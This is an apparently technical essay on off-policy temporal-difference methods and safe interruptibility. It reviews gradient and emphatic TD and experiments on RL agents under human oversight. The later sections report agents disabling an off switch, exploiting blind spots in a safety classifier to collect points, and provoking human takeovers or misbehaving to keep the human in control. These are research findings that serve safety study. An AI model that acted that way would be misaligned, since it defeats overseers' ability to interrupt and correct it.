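Prioritized replay samples surprising experiences more often, and a safety developer would do the same with dangerous ones. Both move the data further from what the agent's own policy would produce, so replaying dangerous experiences more often could also raise the risk of soft divergence. The size of the increase should depend on where the replayed steps lead. In the two-state example, extra updates in state 1 push $w$ away from 0, while extra updates in state 2 pull it back toward 0.

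Suppose a warehouse robot skids towards a ledge, recovers and carries on working. If the developer replays the skid a hundred times as often but replays the minutes after it at the usual rate, the network keeps updating the skid's value from an estimate of what follows that it rarely corrects. State 1 is in the same position. Replaying the whole stretch that follows would supply some of the missing corrections. An accident that ends the episode is less of a concern, because its target is just the reward and includes no estimate of what follows. Van Hasselt and colleagues did not test these alternatives, so the advice rests on the small example.

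A temporary rise in the values can also do harm, because the agent acts on its estimates while it is still learning. If the estimate for driving along the ledge reaches 1,000 before settling at −50, while the estimate for the safe route stays near 20, the robot will take the ledge until the first estimate falls below the second. In an Atari game, this kind of mistake loses points, but a physical robot may be destroyed. A developer who inspects only the finished network would find plausible values and no sign of the earlier rise.

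Logging the largest estimate throughout training would reveal such episodes. A developer who knows the largest possible reward can divide it by $1 - \gamma$ and halt the robot when any estimate exceeds the result. This check misses overestimates below that limit. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the limit is 100, so an estimate of 90 for an action worth 5 would pass.

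## Do gradient and emphatic methods restore the lost guarantees?

A tabular learner's estimates converge to values that don't depend on how often each state was sampled. When states share weights, a method can converge under any mix of data, but the values it reaches may still depend on that mix and may mislead whoever deploys the policy, like Kolter's poor fixed points. Gradient TD and emphatic TD both converge on off-policy data when the estimates are linear, but to different values.

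### Gradient TD

Ordinary TD moves an estimate towards its target and ignores the fact that the same weights also produce the target. Gradient TD chooses a measure of error and moves the weights downhill on it. The measure is the projected Bellman error,

$$\text{PBE}(w) = \lVert \Pi_D (R + \gamma P \Phi w) - \Phi w \rVert_D^2$$

which is the squared distance between the estimates and the closest values to the targets that the weights can produce. It is zero exactly where the projected Bellman equation holds.

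In the two-state example, the estimates are $w$ and $2w$, and both true values are 0. With a discount of 0.9 and equal shares of updates, both targets are $1.8w$. The closest values to these targets that one weight can produce are $1.08w$ and $2.16w$. These differ from the current estimates by $0.08w$ and $0.16w$, so the mean squared error is $0.016w^2$, which is smallest at the correct answer, $w = 0$. Ordinary TD changes $w$ in proportion to $+0.2w$, so it moves $w$ away from 0 and increases this error.

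To follow the gradient, the learner needs the average gap between target and estimate in each state, which a single sample doesn't provide. Suppose the estimate for a state is 1 and its targets are 0 and 2 equally often. The average gap is 0, so the estimate is right, but the average squared gap is 1. A learner trained to reduce the average squared gap would distort its estimates for the next states to make the targets vary less.

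Gradient TD therefore learns a second set of weights, $u$, that predicts the gap from the state's features $\phi(s)$. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, describe the main versions. In the one called TDC, for TD with corrections, the updates for linear estimates are

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \left[\, \delta\, \phi(s) - \gamma\, \hat{h}(s)\, \phi(s') \right], \qquad u \leftarrow u + \alpha \left[\, \delta - \hat{h}(s) \right] \phi(s)$$

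where $\delta$ is the gap in the current sample and $\hat{h}(s) = \phi(s)^\top u$ is the predicted gap. (With off-policy data, an importance ratio multiplies the sampled terms.) The first term in the update for $w$ is ordinary TD. The second allows for the effect of $w$ on the target: where the learner expects the target to exceed the estimate, it also lowers the value of the next state.

In the example, $u$ settles at $0.08w$. The correction then averages $-0.216w$, so the expected change goes from $+0.2w$ to $-0.016w$ and the weight shrinks towards 0.

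Gradient TD's expected update doesn't push the weights away from zero under other data mixes either. With one weight and no rewards, ordinary TD's expected change is $-Aw$, where $A$ is the matrix from the projected Bellman equation, here a single number. If $A$ is negative, $w$ moves away from zero. Gradient TD's expected change is $-(A^2/C)\,w$, where $C$ is the average squared feature, and $A^2/C$ can't be negative. With many weights, $A^2/C$ becomes the matrix $A^\top C^{-1} A$, which is always positive semidefinite.

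Squaring a small number makes it smaller, so learning can be very slow. At a step size of 0.1, $w$ takes about 430 average updates to halve. If state 2 supplies exactly two thirds of the updates, $A$ is 0, the error is 0 for every $w$, and gradient TD has no gradient to follow. Its convergence proofs usually exclude this case by assuming that $A$ is nonsingular. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* notes that $A$ is always nonsingular for on-policy data but can be singular for off-policy data.

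Gradient TD's solution still depends on the sampling distribution, because $D$ appears in the error it minimises. It solves the same equation as ordinary TD, $Aw = b$. On Hallak and Mannor's chain of 100 states, it would settle at 11.92 on the behaviour policy's data and 88.08 on the target policy's, just as TD does. In Kolter's example, with 71.2% of updates from the first state, ordinary TD moves away from the fixed point at −5.27, whereas gradient TD converges to it. A developer would notice estimates that diverge, but could more easily miss estimates that converge to a negative value for two states worth about 1.

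### Emphatic TD

Emphatic TD reweights the updates, so it changes the fixed point as well as the path to it. If one state's estimate serves as a target for another, the learner should update it in proportion. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, imagine that at every step the target policy takes over from the behaviour policy. They weight each state by how often the target policy would then visit it, with later visits counting for less. The learner keeps track of this with a single number, the follow-on trace:

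$$F_t = i(S_t) + \gamma\, \rho_{t-1} F_{t-1}$$

The interest $i(S_t)$ is set by the user and expresses how much accuracy matters in that state. The ratio $\rho_{t-1}$ is the target policy's probability of the previous action divided by the behaviour policy's. If the target policy would never have taken that action, the ratio is 0 and the trace drops back to the interest. The weight on the update, called the emphasis, is

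$$M_t = \lambda\, i(S_t) + (1 - \lambda) F_t$$

The emphasis equals the trace when $\lambda$ is 0 (one-step targets) and equals the interest when $\lambda$ is 1 (complete returns), because complete returns contain no estimates.

Sutton and colleagues apply this to a version of the two-state example with two actions. The behaviour policy moves left or right with equal probability, so it spends half its time in each state. The target policy always moves right, into state 2. With an interest of 1 everywhere, the emphasis on state 1 is 0.5, because an agent following the target policy is only there if it starts there. The emphasis on state 2 is

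$$0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots = 9.5$$

Putting these weights in place of the equal shares changes the expected update from $+0.2w$ to

$$w\,(0.5 \times 0.8 - 4 \times 9.5 \times 0.1) = -3.4w$$

Sutton and colleagues prove that the expected update is stable for any behaviour policy with coverage if the policy keeps visiting every state, the interest is positive and no feature is redundant. *Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (Mahmood, Yu and colleagues, 2015) reports Yu's proof that, under these conditions, the estimates converge with probability 1 if the step sizes shrink roughly like $1/t$. Some states may have zero interest, as long as the states that receive emphasis have enough distinct features between them.

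### How good are the emphatic values?

The emphasis also limits the error at the fixed point. If $m(s)$ is the average emphasis that state $s$ receives with one-step targets, then

$$m(s') = d(s')\, i(s') + \gamma \sum_s m(s)\, P(s' \mid s)$$

The discounted emphasis flowing into a state can't exceed the state's own emphasis. So if errors are weighted by $m$, averaging over next states enlarges them by at most $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, and multiplying by the discount leaves a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma}$, which is below 1. The projection doesn't enlarge them either. It follows that

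$$\lVert \Phi w - V \rVert_m \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\, \lVert \Pi_m V - V \rVert_m$$

At a discount of 0.99, the error is at most 10 times the smallest achievable, compared with about 7 times for ordinary TD on the target policy's own data. The bound holds for any behaviour policy that meets the theorem's conditions. But it limits only the emphasis-weighted average error, so a state with very little emphasis can still have a poor estimate.

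Emphatic methods fix the problem in Kolter's example. The target policy is equally likely to move to either state, whichever state it is in, so most of the emphasis is split evenly between the two. When the first state supplies 71.2% of the data, it receives only 50.2% of the emphasis, and the learned weight settles near 1 instead of at −5.27.

On the chain of 100 states, emphatic TD helps much less. Its estimate is 14.5, barely above ordinary TD's 11.92. This is the average true value of the states in which the behaviour policy spends its time, so it is the right forecast if the target policy takes over from one of those states. But in a long deployment the target policy drifts into the half of the chain that gives reward, so 88.08 is the better forecast and 14.5 is far too low.

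Multiplying each update by every importance ratio since the start of the data would in theory recover the target policy's distribution. Sutton and colleagues note that researchers abandoned this approach because its variance is extremely high. Emphatic TD discounts older ratios, which lowers the variance, but its solution still depends on the states where the data began.

Emphatic TD also doesn't restore indifference to interruption, because an overseer who changes how often the agent visits each state changes $d(s)$ and therefore the emphasis. The method needs the ratios $\rho$, so the developer has to know how likely the overseer was to override each action. If the overseer always blocks an action that the target policy would take, coverage fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

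### Using interest to protect hazardous states

Interest lets a developer specify which states matter most, for example by setting it to 1 in ordinary states and 100 near a ledge.

Multiplying each update by the interest, the obvious way to use such a setting, can make learning diverge. Mahmood and colleagues show this with two states that have features of 1 and 2, an interest of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and no discounting. The weight diverges because no update corrects the second state's estimate. Emphatic TD passes the first state's interest on to the second, so both states get equal emphasis and the weight no longer diverges.

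The same applies if state 1 in the two-state example is dangerous and has an interest of 100, while state 2 has an interest of 1. With equal sampling and a discount of 0.9, multiplying the updates by these interests gives an expected change of $+39.8w$. Emphatic TD raises the emphasis on state 2 to 455, which makes the expected change $-142w$.

If the warehouse robot skids towards a ledge and recovers, emphatic TD would put extra weight on the minutes after the skid as well as on the skid itself. With a discount of 0.99, a skid with an interest of 100 still adds about 37 to the emphasis a hundred steps later if the robot keeps following the target policy.

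However, interest doesn't remove the trade-off between states. In the yard example, each trip ends the episode, so the emphasis equals the interest. If nine trips in ten are dry, an interest of 36 in wet yards gives them 80% of the weight, and the robot again stays indoors on dry days. The learner also receives only features, so the developer can't assign a separate interest to a hazard that has the same features as a safe state.

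### Why emphatic TD is hard to run

The follow-on trace multiplies importance ratios together, so a few large ratios in a row can make it very large. In the two-action version of the example, $\rho$ is 2 for a move to the right and 0 for a move to the left, so each move to the right multiplies the old trace by 1.8. The trace averages 10, but after ten moves to the right it is about 802. If the eleventh move is also to the right and the step size is 0.1, that single update multiplies $w$ by about −63. The average square of the trace grows by a factor of 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 at each step, so its variance is infinite.

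Baird's counterexample is worse. Its behaviour policy takes the target policy's action one time in seven, so $\rho$ is 7 or 0. At a discount of 0.99, the trace should average 100, but most of that average comes from runs of the target action too long to ever appear in a simulation. A million steps would contain, on average, only about one run of seven target actions. The average trace over those steps would be nearer 8 than 100, and a handful of very large updates would dominate learning. The expected update is stable, but the updates in a simulation of any practical length may look nothing like it.

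*A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton, 2017) compared emphatic and ordinary TD on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top, with no discounting. The target policy always pushes in the direction the car is already moving. The learner estimated this policy's values using five overlapping 4-by-4 grids over position and speed. Each setting had 50 runs of 500,000 episodes. To measure the error, Ghiassian and colleagues sampled 500 states from the behaviour policy and found the true value of each by running the target policy from it 1,000 times.

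On the target policy's own data, emphatic TD reached a lower final error than ordinary TD. The two methods differ even on this data because, without discounting, the emphatic trace counts the steps since the start of the episode, so later steps get more weight. Ordinary TD's error was briefly even lower before it rose to its final level. A developer who could measure the true error might stop training at that low point, but the true values are unknown outside a test like this one.

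In the off-policy test, the behaviour policy chose a random action 10% of the time. Emphatic TD again had the lower final error whenever it converged, but it learned much more slowly. It needed step sizes of around $10^{-7}$ to control the variance, and only a narrow range worked. The mismatch between the policies was mild. With three actions, the ratio for a matching action is about 1.07, but the product over 100 matching steps is about 990.

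Ghiassian and colleagues also give an example by Yu in which ordinary TD diverges on its own policy's data. Two states alternate, and the learner bootstraps fully at one and not at all at the other. A developer might do something similar by bootstrapping less in dangerous states. Emphatic TD remains stable here because its emphasis depends on how much the learner bootstraps at each state.

### Target networks and longer returns

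Other remedies leave the sampling weights alone and change the targets. A target network can't by itself save the two-state example, where each complete fit to frozen targets multiplies $w$ by 1.08. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, add a penalty on large weights, with strength $\eta$. Each fit then multiplies $w$ by

$$\frac{2.7}{2.5 + \eta}$$

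which is below 1 when $\eta$ exceeds 0.2.

Linear learners that combine a target network with ridge regularization of strength $\eta$ provably converge to the solution of $(A + \eta I)w = b$, under several conditions. The features must be small enough relative to $\eta$, and none may be redundant. The target network must change much more slowly than the main one, and the learner must cap the size of its weights at a suitably large value. The behaviour policy must keep visiting every state and action. The result for Q-learning does not require the behaviour and target policies to be similar. It also allows the behaviour policy to change as the agent learns, provided that the policy changes smoothly with the estimates. This is closer to how agents train than a proof for one fixed behaviour policy.

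The theorem for evaluating a fixed policy also bounds the error, but the bound can be very loose. The term due to the penalty is divided by the rarest state-action pair's frequency raised to the power 2.5. If that pair makes up 1% of the data, dividing by this factor makes the term 100,000 times larger.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on Kolter's example. At $\eta = 0.01$ the error still shot up at one sampling mix, but at 0.02 and 0.03 it stayed bounded at every mix. The solution can still be inaccurate when the error is bounded. With the features used earlier and $\eta = 0.02$, the weight should be near 1 but settles at 0.36 on the target policy's own mix. When 90% of the updates come from the first state, it settles at −0.95, whereas the unpenalised fixed point was a fairly good 0.96.

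On Baird's example, their target-network methods converged even without the penalty, while ordinary TD and Q-learning diverged with or without a mild penalty. Fitting each frozen target completely works there because Baird's weights can represent any set of state values, as a table can. The two-state example has only one weight, so the same approach needs the penalty.

Longer returns reduce the influence of the next estimate. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* proves that linear TD converges once the number of steps $n$ is large enough. In the two-state example with equal shares, the expected change is proportional to

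$$-(2.5 - 3\gamma^n)\,w$$

At a discount of 0.9, two steps are enough to make $w$ shrink, while a discount of 0.99 requires 19. The paper's general formula gives safe thresholds of 4 and 35 steps, respectively. The threshold grows as the discount approaches 1, but only logarithmically as the rarest state gets rarer. Below the threshold, a longer return isn't always safer, because the property that guarantees a learner's stability can hold at $n$ steps and fail at $n+1$.

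The proof multiplies each update by the importance ratios of all $n$ actions. If the behaviour policy in the two-state example moves left and right at random, a 19-step return gets a nonzero weight only when all 19 moves are to the right. This happens about once in 524,000 attempts, and the weight is then about 524,000. Leaving out the ratios avoids this variance but lets interruptions affect the targets again.

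As $n$ grows, the solution approaches the best fit to the true values under the sampling distribution, so it still depends on the mix.

### Gradient TD in neural networks

For a neural network, the projected Bellman error needs a more general definition, because there is no fixed list of features to project onto. Elelimy and colleagues build on one that uses a second network to predict the gap:

$$\overline{\text{PBE}}(w) = \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_s d(s) \left[\, 2\, \delta_\pi(s)\, h(s) - h(s)^2 \right]$$

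Here $\delta_\pi(s)$ is the average gap in state $s$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of functions that the second network can represent. If that network can represent any function, the best $h(s)$ is $\delta_\pi(s)$, and the sum becomes the average squared gap. If both networks are linear with the same features, the formula reduces to the earlier definition. The frequencies $d(s)$ remain in the formula in both cases.

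Elelimy and colleagues extended this error to multi-step returns and used the resulting updates to replace the part of PPO that learns state values. They tested this agent, Gradient PPO, on four simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark, with 30 runs on each. It clearly outperformed ordinary PPO on Ant and HalfCheetah, performed about as well on Walker and Hopper, and ran at about the same speed. The comparison wasn't quite even, because they tuned the settings for Gradient PPO but used standard ones for PPO. For example, the value network's step size was ten times larger in Gradient PPO.

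They also built QRC(λ), a version of Q-learning that updates after every step and stores no past experience. On five simplified Atari games, again with 30 runs each, it beat both a tuned multi-step Q-learner and StreamQ, a recent method that also stores none.

The best results came from a variant that penalises the second set of weights. A strong penalty pushes the predicted gap towards zero, so the method approaches ordinary TD. In the two-state example, $w$ shrinks only if the penalty is below 0.2. At 1, the setting in these experiments, the expected change is $+0.046w$ and the weight diverges. The highest-scoring variant therefore doesn't keep gradient TD's guarantee under every sampling mix. The neural networks may still have been stable, since the scale of the features matters and their data came mostly from recent versions of the agent's own policy.

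Some of the advantage of gradient updates may have come from how the agents set their step sizes. Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a new rule for choosing step sizes based on how strongly each weight affects the network's outputs. They ran agents with and without gradient corrections on seven MuJoCo tasks, for 5 million steps and 30 runs each. With the new rule, the ordinary TD agent matched or beat the gradient version on every task. Q-learners with and without gradient corrections also performed similarly on the five simplified Atari games. Elelimy and White suggest that better step sizes helped to close the gap.

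The same paper shows that step sizes can change what a learner converges to. If linear TD uses a step size $\alpha(s)$ that depends on the state, and applies it when recording that state's contribution, it has the same fixed point as if states were sampled in proportion to $\alpha(s)d(s)$. Doubling the step size in wet yards therefore has the same effect on the final estimate as doubling the number of wet trips. Common optimisers vary the step size across weights and over time, which this theorem doesn't cover. Still, a developer who chooses a sampling mix should check that the optimiser isn't partly undoing it.

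None of these experiments used deliberately skewed data. They show that gradient methods can work well in neural networks, but high scores when an agent learns from its own experience are weak evidence that its value estimates would stay reliable under frequent interruptions or heavy replay of accidents.

Emphatic TD is harder to combine with ordinary experience replay because the trace depends on the actions that led up to each step, whereas replay usually draws steps in isolation. The agent could store the trace with each step, but the ratios in it would go out of date as the target policy changed. Long products of ratios could also cause a single huge update, which a network has no protection against.

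### What the proofs cover

| Method | Convergence with linear estimates | Values at the end | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient TD | Yes, if $A$ is nonsingular | TD's fixed point for the sampled mix | Local optimum expected for one version, no proof for TDC |
| Emphatic TD | Yes, with coverage and known action probabilities | Fixed point weighted by emphasis, with bounded error | Proof doesn't apply |
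| Target network and weight penalty | Yes, with small features and a slow target network | Penalised fixed point for the sampled mix | Left to future work |
| Long multi-step returns | Yes, once $n$ is large enough | Close to the best fit for the sampled mix | Proof doesn't apply |

GTD2 is the version of gradient TD with a partial guarantee for neural networks. It follows the gradient of the general error directly, and Elelimy and colleagues expect it to reach a local optimum, a point that no small change to the weights would improve, though a much better solution may exist elsewhere. TDC performs better in practice, but nobody has proved that it converges with nonlinear estimates.

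Most of these results concern the values of a fixed policy, whereas safe interruptibility concerns an agent that improves its policy as it learns. The maximum in Q-learning's target makes the problem harder even with linear estimates. Zhang and colleagues note that Greedy-GQ, a gradient version of Q-learning, is only guaranteed to reach a point where the gradient of the error is zero, which may not be the minimum. Their own method converges for Q-learning, but to penalised values that depend on the behaviour policy.

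Gradient and emphatic TD restore both guarantees for a fixed policy if the features can represent the true values exactly. Both methods then converge to those values however often an overseer interrupts, provided that coverage holds, the developer knows the ratios, and, for gradient TD, $A$ is nonsingular. A large neural network may also be able to represent the true values, but no proof shows that training will find them.

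## Did these properties hold when neural-network agents were trained?

No theorem establishes whether a neural network trained by Q-learning will stay indifferent to interruption, or whether it will keep avoiding a danger it has learned to avoid, but researchers have tested both in trained agents. In one very small world, a Q-learning network stayed indifferent to its off switch. Avoidance of danger was less reliable, and several networks returned to dangerous actions as they kept learning or as soon as their overseer was gone.

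### An off switch in a small warehouse

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built test worlds on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In the off-switch world, an agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal within 100 steps. The direct route to the goal crosses a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. A button off that route disables the interruption.

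An interrupted episode scores −100, so an agent that doesn't press the button averages less than (50 − 100)/2 = −25. Pressing the button requires only a short detour, and the agent then reaches the goal every time. The policy with the highest reward therefore disables the off switch, while a safely interruptible agent takes the direct route and doesn't prevent the interruption.

Leike and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow is an off-policy learner that adds several improvements to the deep Q-network. A2C is an on-policy learner that adjusts its policy directly, using its own recent behaviour. Both used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for a million steps. A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow ignored it. Langlois and Everitt later found the same difference among tabular agents.

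Rainbow's result depended on which action it recorded during an interruption. When an interruption holds the agent on the tile, the agent may choose "left", towards the goal, but the action that takes effect is "up", into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from "up" rather than "left".

A rough calculation shows why this matters, even for a table. Suppose the cell beyond the tile is worth 45 and the discount is 0.99. If the records contain the executed action, "left" always works, and its value is −1 + 0.99 × 45, or about 44. Now suppose they contain the chosen action, and each interruption lasts 90 steps. For every "left" that moves the agent forward, 90 show it going nowhere, so the value $x$ satisfies

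$$x = -1 + 0.99 \left( \frac{1}{91} \times 45 + \frac{90}{91}\, x \right)$$

which gives about −24. The button now looks well worth the detour. As with Armstrong's deleted episodes, the records misstate what an action leads to.

The result probably also depended on one-step targets. Rainbow normally uses multi-step returns, which would have let interruptions affect its targets. Leike and colleagues switched off multi-step returns to keep the agent from learning partly about its own behaviour. They mention this effect when discussing an earlier version of the whisky task, where drinking makes most of the agent's later moves random.

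With one-step targets, Rainbow drank the whisky, as Langlois and Everitt's tabular Q-learner later did. With three-step returns, it soon learned not to, as did a version that used Sarsa's update. So one-step targets protected the off switch but also led to the harmful choice of drinking the whisky. Leike and colleagues don't report how an agent trained with three-step returns treated the off switch.

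### How much a small grid can show

A grid this small contains few situations, and the network has 10,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone, so it could probably fit each position separately, much as a table does. The experiment is good evidence that using a neural network doesn't by itself destroy indifference to interruption. But it provides little evidence about the go-or-stay example, in which one weight had to fit two states and the overseer's interventions determined the compromise between them.

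The interruptions also stopped only half of the agent's attempts throughout training, so the data always covered the route beyond the tile. Safe interruptibility requires interruptions to succeed almost every time in the long run, which makes data from that route increasingly rare. Because the interruption rate never varied, the experiment could not show whether the learned values depended on it.

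Leike and colleagues ran each agent with 20 random seeds and dropped the five worst runs, because A2C's training sometimes collapsed. That is reasonable for comparing typical scores, but a developer who needs to know whether an off switch works would want to see the dropped runs too.

Results from another world in the same suite suggest that the behaviour might not carry over to a new layout. The agents learned to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, which was one cell higher or lower in the test. Rainbow's average score was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. Leike and colleagues describe their worlds as minimal checks, and note that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none.

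### Interruptions on the cart-pole

Möhn tested interruption with linear function approximation, which uses fewer weights. The task was cart-pole, in which an agent keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it left or right. In half the runs, the agent was interrupted whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units right of centre. Each learner trained for at least 156 rounds of 200 episodes. If interruptions influenced the learners, their carts should have spent more time on the left.

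| Learner | Mean position with interruptions | Mean position without |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.160 | −0.074 |
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.116 | −0.056 |

Both carts were further left on average when interruptions occurred, and the shift was larger for Q-learning, the method that should be indifferent to interruptions. But both shifts were small compared with the variation within each condition, where the cart's position had a standard deviation between 0.37 and 0.49, more than four times the larger shift.

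Möhn drew no conclusion from these numbers. In an earlier version of the experiment, he had concluded that interruptions clearly influenced both learners, although the results varied a lot between runs. That version was also flawed because an uninterrupted cart could cross the line, wander about and come back, and the extra time steps made even an indifferent learner look biased. The new version discards everything after a crossing, but Möhn was unsure whether this makes the comparison fair. The distribution of positions also took very long to settle. For Q-learning, it was stable for six million steps and then began to change again. Möhn did not rule out mistakes in his own code.

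Even a clear shift to the left would not have been evidence against the interruptibility theorem. The theorem covers interruptions that override the agent's actions while the task continues, but Möhn's interruptions ended the episode. The agent earns a point for every step the pole stays up, so ending early loses it the points it would still have earned. A tabular Q-learner would also learn to avoid this, and correctly, because avoiding the line on the right has become part of the task. Möhn lists overriding the policy, with the schedules from Orseau and Armstrong's proof, as future work.

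### How a network forgets a danger

An agent that learns to avoid accidents stops producing data about them. If it replays only recent experience, the last accident eventually drops out of its replay buffer. If it keeps all its experience, accidents make up an ever smaller share of its updates. This doesn't erase what a tabular learner knows, because an entry that gets no updates keeps its value. In a neural network, updates from other situations can overwrite what the agent learned about accidents, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

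The robot with three weights (one for dry yards, one for wet yards and one for yards in general) shows how this happens. Suppose it has learned the right values, 1 for a dry trip and −1 for a wet one. It now stays in when it rains, so all its trips are dry. Then it gets better at its outdoor work, and a dry trip becomes worth 4. Training closes the gap of 3 by raising the dry weight and the general weight by 1.5 each. The wet estimate includes the general weight, so it rises from −1 to 0.5, and the robot goes out in the rain again. A few bad trips will correct the estimate, but the next improvement on dry days will raise it again. These weights can represent both values exactly, so the error comes from the missing data on wet trips, not from a lack of capacity.

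Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) designed a game to show this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A player stands on a slope, at a position between 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top, and moves about 0.01 left or right at each step, with some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. A good policy only needs to step back whenever the position is above some threshold.

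A deep Q-network with 128 hidden units learned to stay on the hill but later always moved right, towards the edge. On cart-pole, where a perfect policy never drops the pole, the network eventually failed at a constant rate.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe is near. Whenever one occurs, the states from the last few steps before it go into a danger buffer, and earlier states go into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each. Because catastrophes are rare, the agent can afford to keep every danger state for good. The Q-learning target then becomes

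$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $F(s')$ is the predicted probability of an imminent catastrophe and $\lambda$, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty.

The penalty changes the objective, so it could reduce the agent's reward. Lipton and colleagues bound the loss for rewards between 0 and 1. If the best policy under the original objective spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger states, its penalties average at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ per step. The best policy under the penalised objective must score at least as well on that objective, and its true reward is at least as high as its penalised score because the true reward excludes the penalties. Its average reward is therefore at least the best possible average minus $\lambda\varepsilon$.

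The Atari experiments used a fear factor of 0.5. If the best policy spent 2% of its time near danger, the agent would lose at most 0.01 reward per step. In the hill experiment the factor was 40, so the same 2% would allow a loss of 0.8 per step, most of the available reward. This bound on lost reward also doesn't limit how many catastrophes occur. Lipton and colleagues prove separately that errors in the fear model matter less as its data grow, but an appendix adds a term for how far the agent's state distribution moves between updates, so a changing sampling distribution is a problem for the fear model too.

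In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In cart-pole, when the danger zone was only a few steps long, some fear models predicted a failure just five moves ahead, too late to prevent it. A zone of 20 steps worked better. Lipton and colleagues also tested fear models on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The fear model raised the score in all three games and also reduced the number of lives lost in Asteroids. In Seaquest, the agent lost lives at about the same rate as before, possibly because it was trading lives for points.

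### Does replaying the accidents help?

The obvious data-based remedy for forgetting is to sample catastrophes more often. Lipton and colleagues tried this on their two simple tasks and found no improvement over the plain network. Their successful method uses a balanced set of dangerous and safe states only to train the fear model. The agent is then penalized based on that model's output, so the method partly changes the objective.

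Other results are mixed. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps. Its developers saved the starting point of each episode that ended badly and started some later episodes from those points. The agent moved more cautiously and its learned values changed noticeably, but its average reward did not improve. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) describes a method that stores safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers and replays the unsafe experience more often. The paper reports that this effectively reduces forgetting.

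Restarting from a dangerous situation produces new experience under the current policy, while replay trains the network on old records again. Neither guarantees that the training data will include the particular danger that the latest policy is becoming more likely to encounter.

### When the human stops blocking

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested what happens after human oversight ends. For about four and a half hours, a person watched an agent learn an Atari game and blocked every action that would have caused a catastrophe. In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the real game but easy to recognise. For each blocked action, the agent received a penalty larger than anything it could win in an episode.

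In one condition, the blocking then stopped and only the penalty remained. The agent mostly avoided catastrophes but kept causing some, at a rate that seemed to level off above zero.

To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues took an agent that had mastered Pong under continued blocking and counted the catastrophes it attempted per episode. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it sampled actions from its policy or always took the most probable one.

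| Choice of action | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0.079 | 0 |

Taking the most probable action lowered the catastrophe rate only when learning was off, which suggests that random choices were not the main cause during learning. While the agent was learning, the probability that its policy gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3. The agent used A3C, a relative of A2C that trains on its latest experience and stores none of it, so the effect of an old penalty on the policy could fade quickly.

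Freezing the network after training would stop this kind of forgetting, but the developer would have to freeze it at a good moment. A copy saved when the probability was 0.3 would be dangerous for as long as anyone used it, and its score in ordinary play might look normal.

Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier on the human's blocking decisions and let it take over permanently. It blocked every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, an early version worked until the agent had played 16 million frames. The agent then learned to die at the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier had not learned to recognise deaths, so that it could repeat the level for more points. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the classifier, the death rate fell by a factor of 20, though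 not to zero.

The classifier also becomes harder to train as the agent becomes safer, because there are fewer catastrophes to label. At first, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and labelling 120 catastrophes took four hours. An agent that already avoided catastrophes would attempt about one per 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take a person 110 days.

### Learning to depend on the overseer

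Agents can also fail without an overseer because they have learned to rely on one. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained simulated cars with a human who could take the wheel at any time. The agent received no reward from the environment and learned values from the human's choices. These values described the human and the agent driving together, so an agent that maximised them could do well by steering off the road when it was near the edge, because the human would then take over and drive properly. Such an agent failed when tested alone.

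Li and colleagues fixed this by penalizing the agent for causing a takeover. The penalty depends on how far the agent's action differed from the human's, and applies only at the first step of the takeover. With this penalty, their agents learned to drive in unfamiliar traffic without help. The method deliberately gives up indifference to interruption. The agent learns to avoid takeovers, which its designers want when each takeover marks a mistake. If the interruption were an off switch that people also used for maintenance, the same penalty would teach the agent to avoid being switched off even when it had made no mistake.

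Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) saw a cruder version of the problem in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. In preliminary tests, they tried to reward the human's good actions by giving +1 for every step under human control. The agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the human would stay in control. They also could not give the blocked actions a reward of −1, because Q-learning needs the next state to compute a target, and the state a blocked action would have led to is unknown. Their method instead trains the network directly to output +1 for the human's action and −1 for the blocked one, and TD learning spreads those values to other states.

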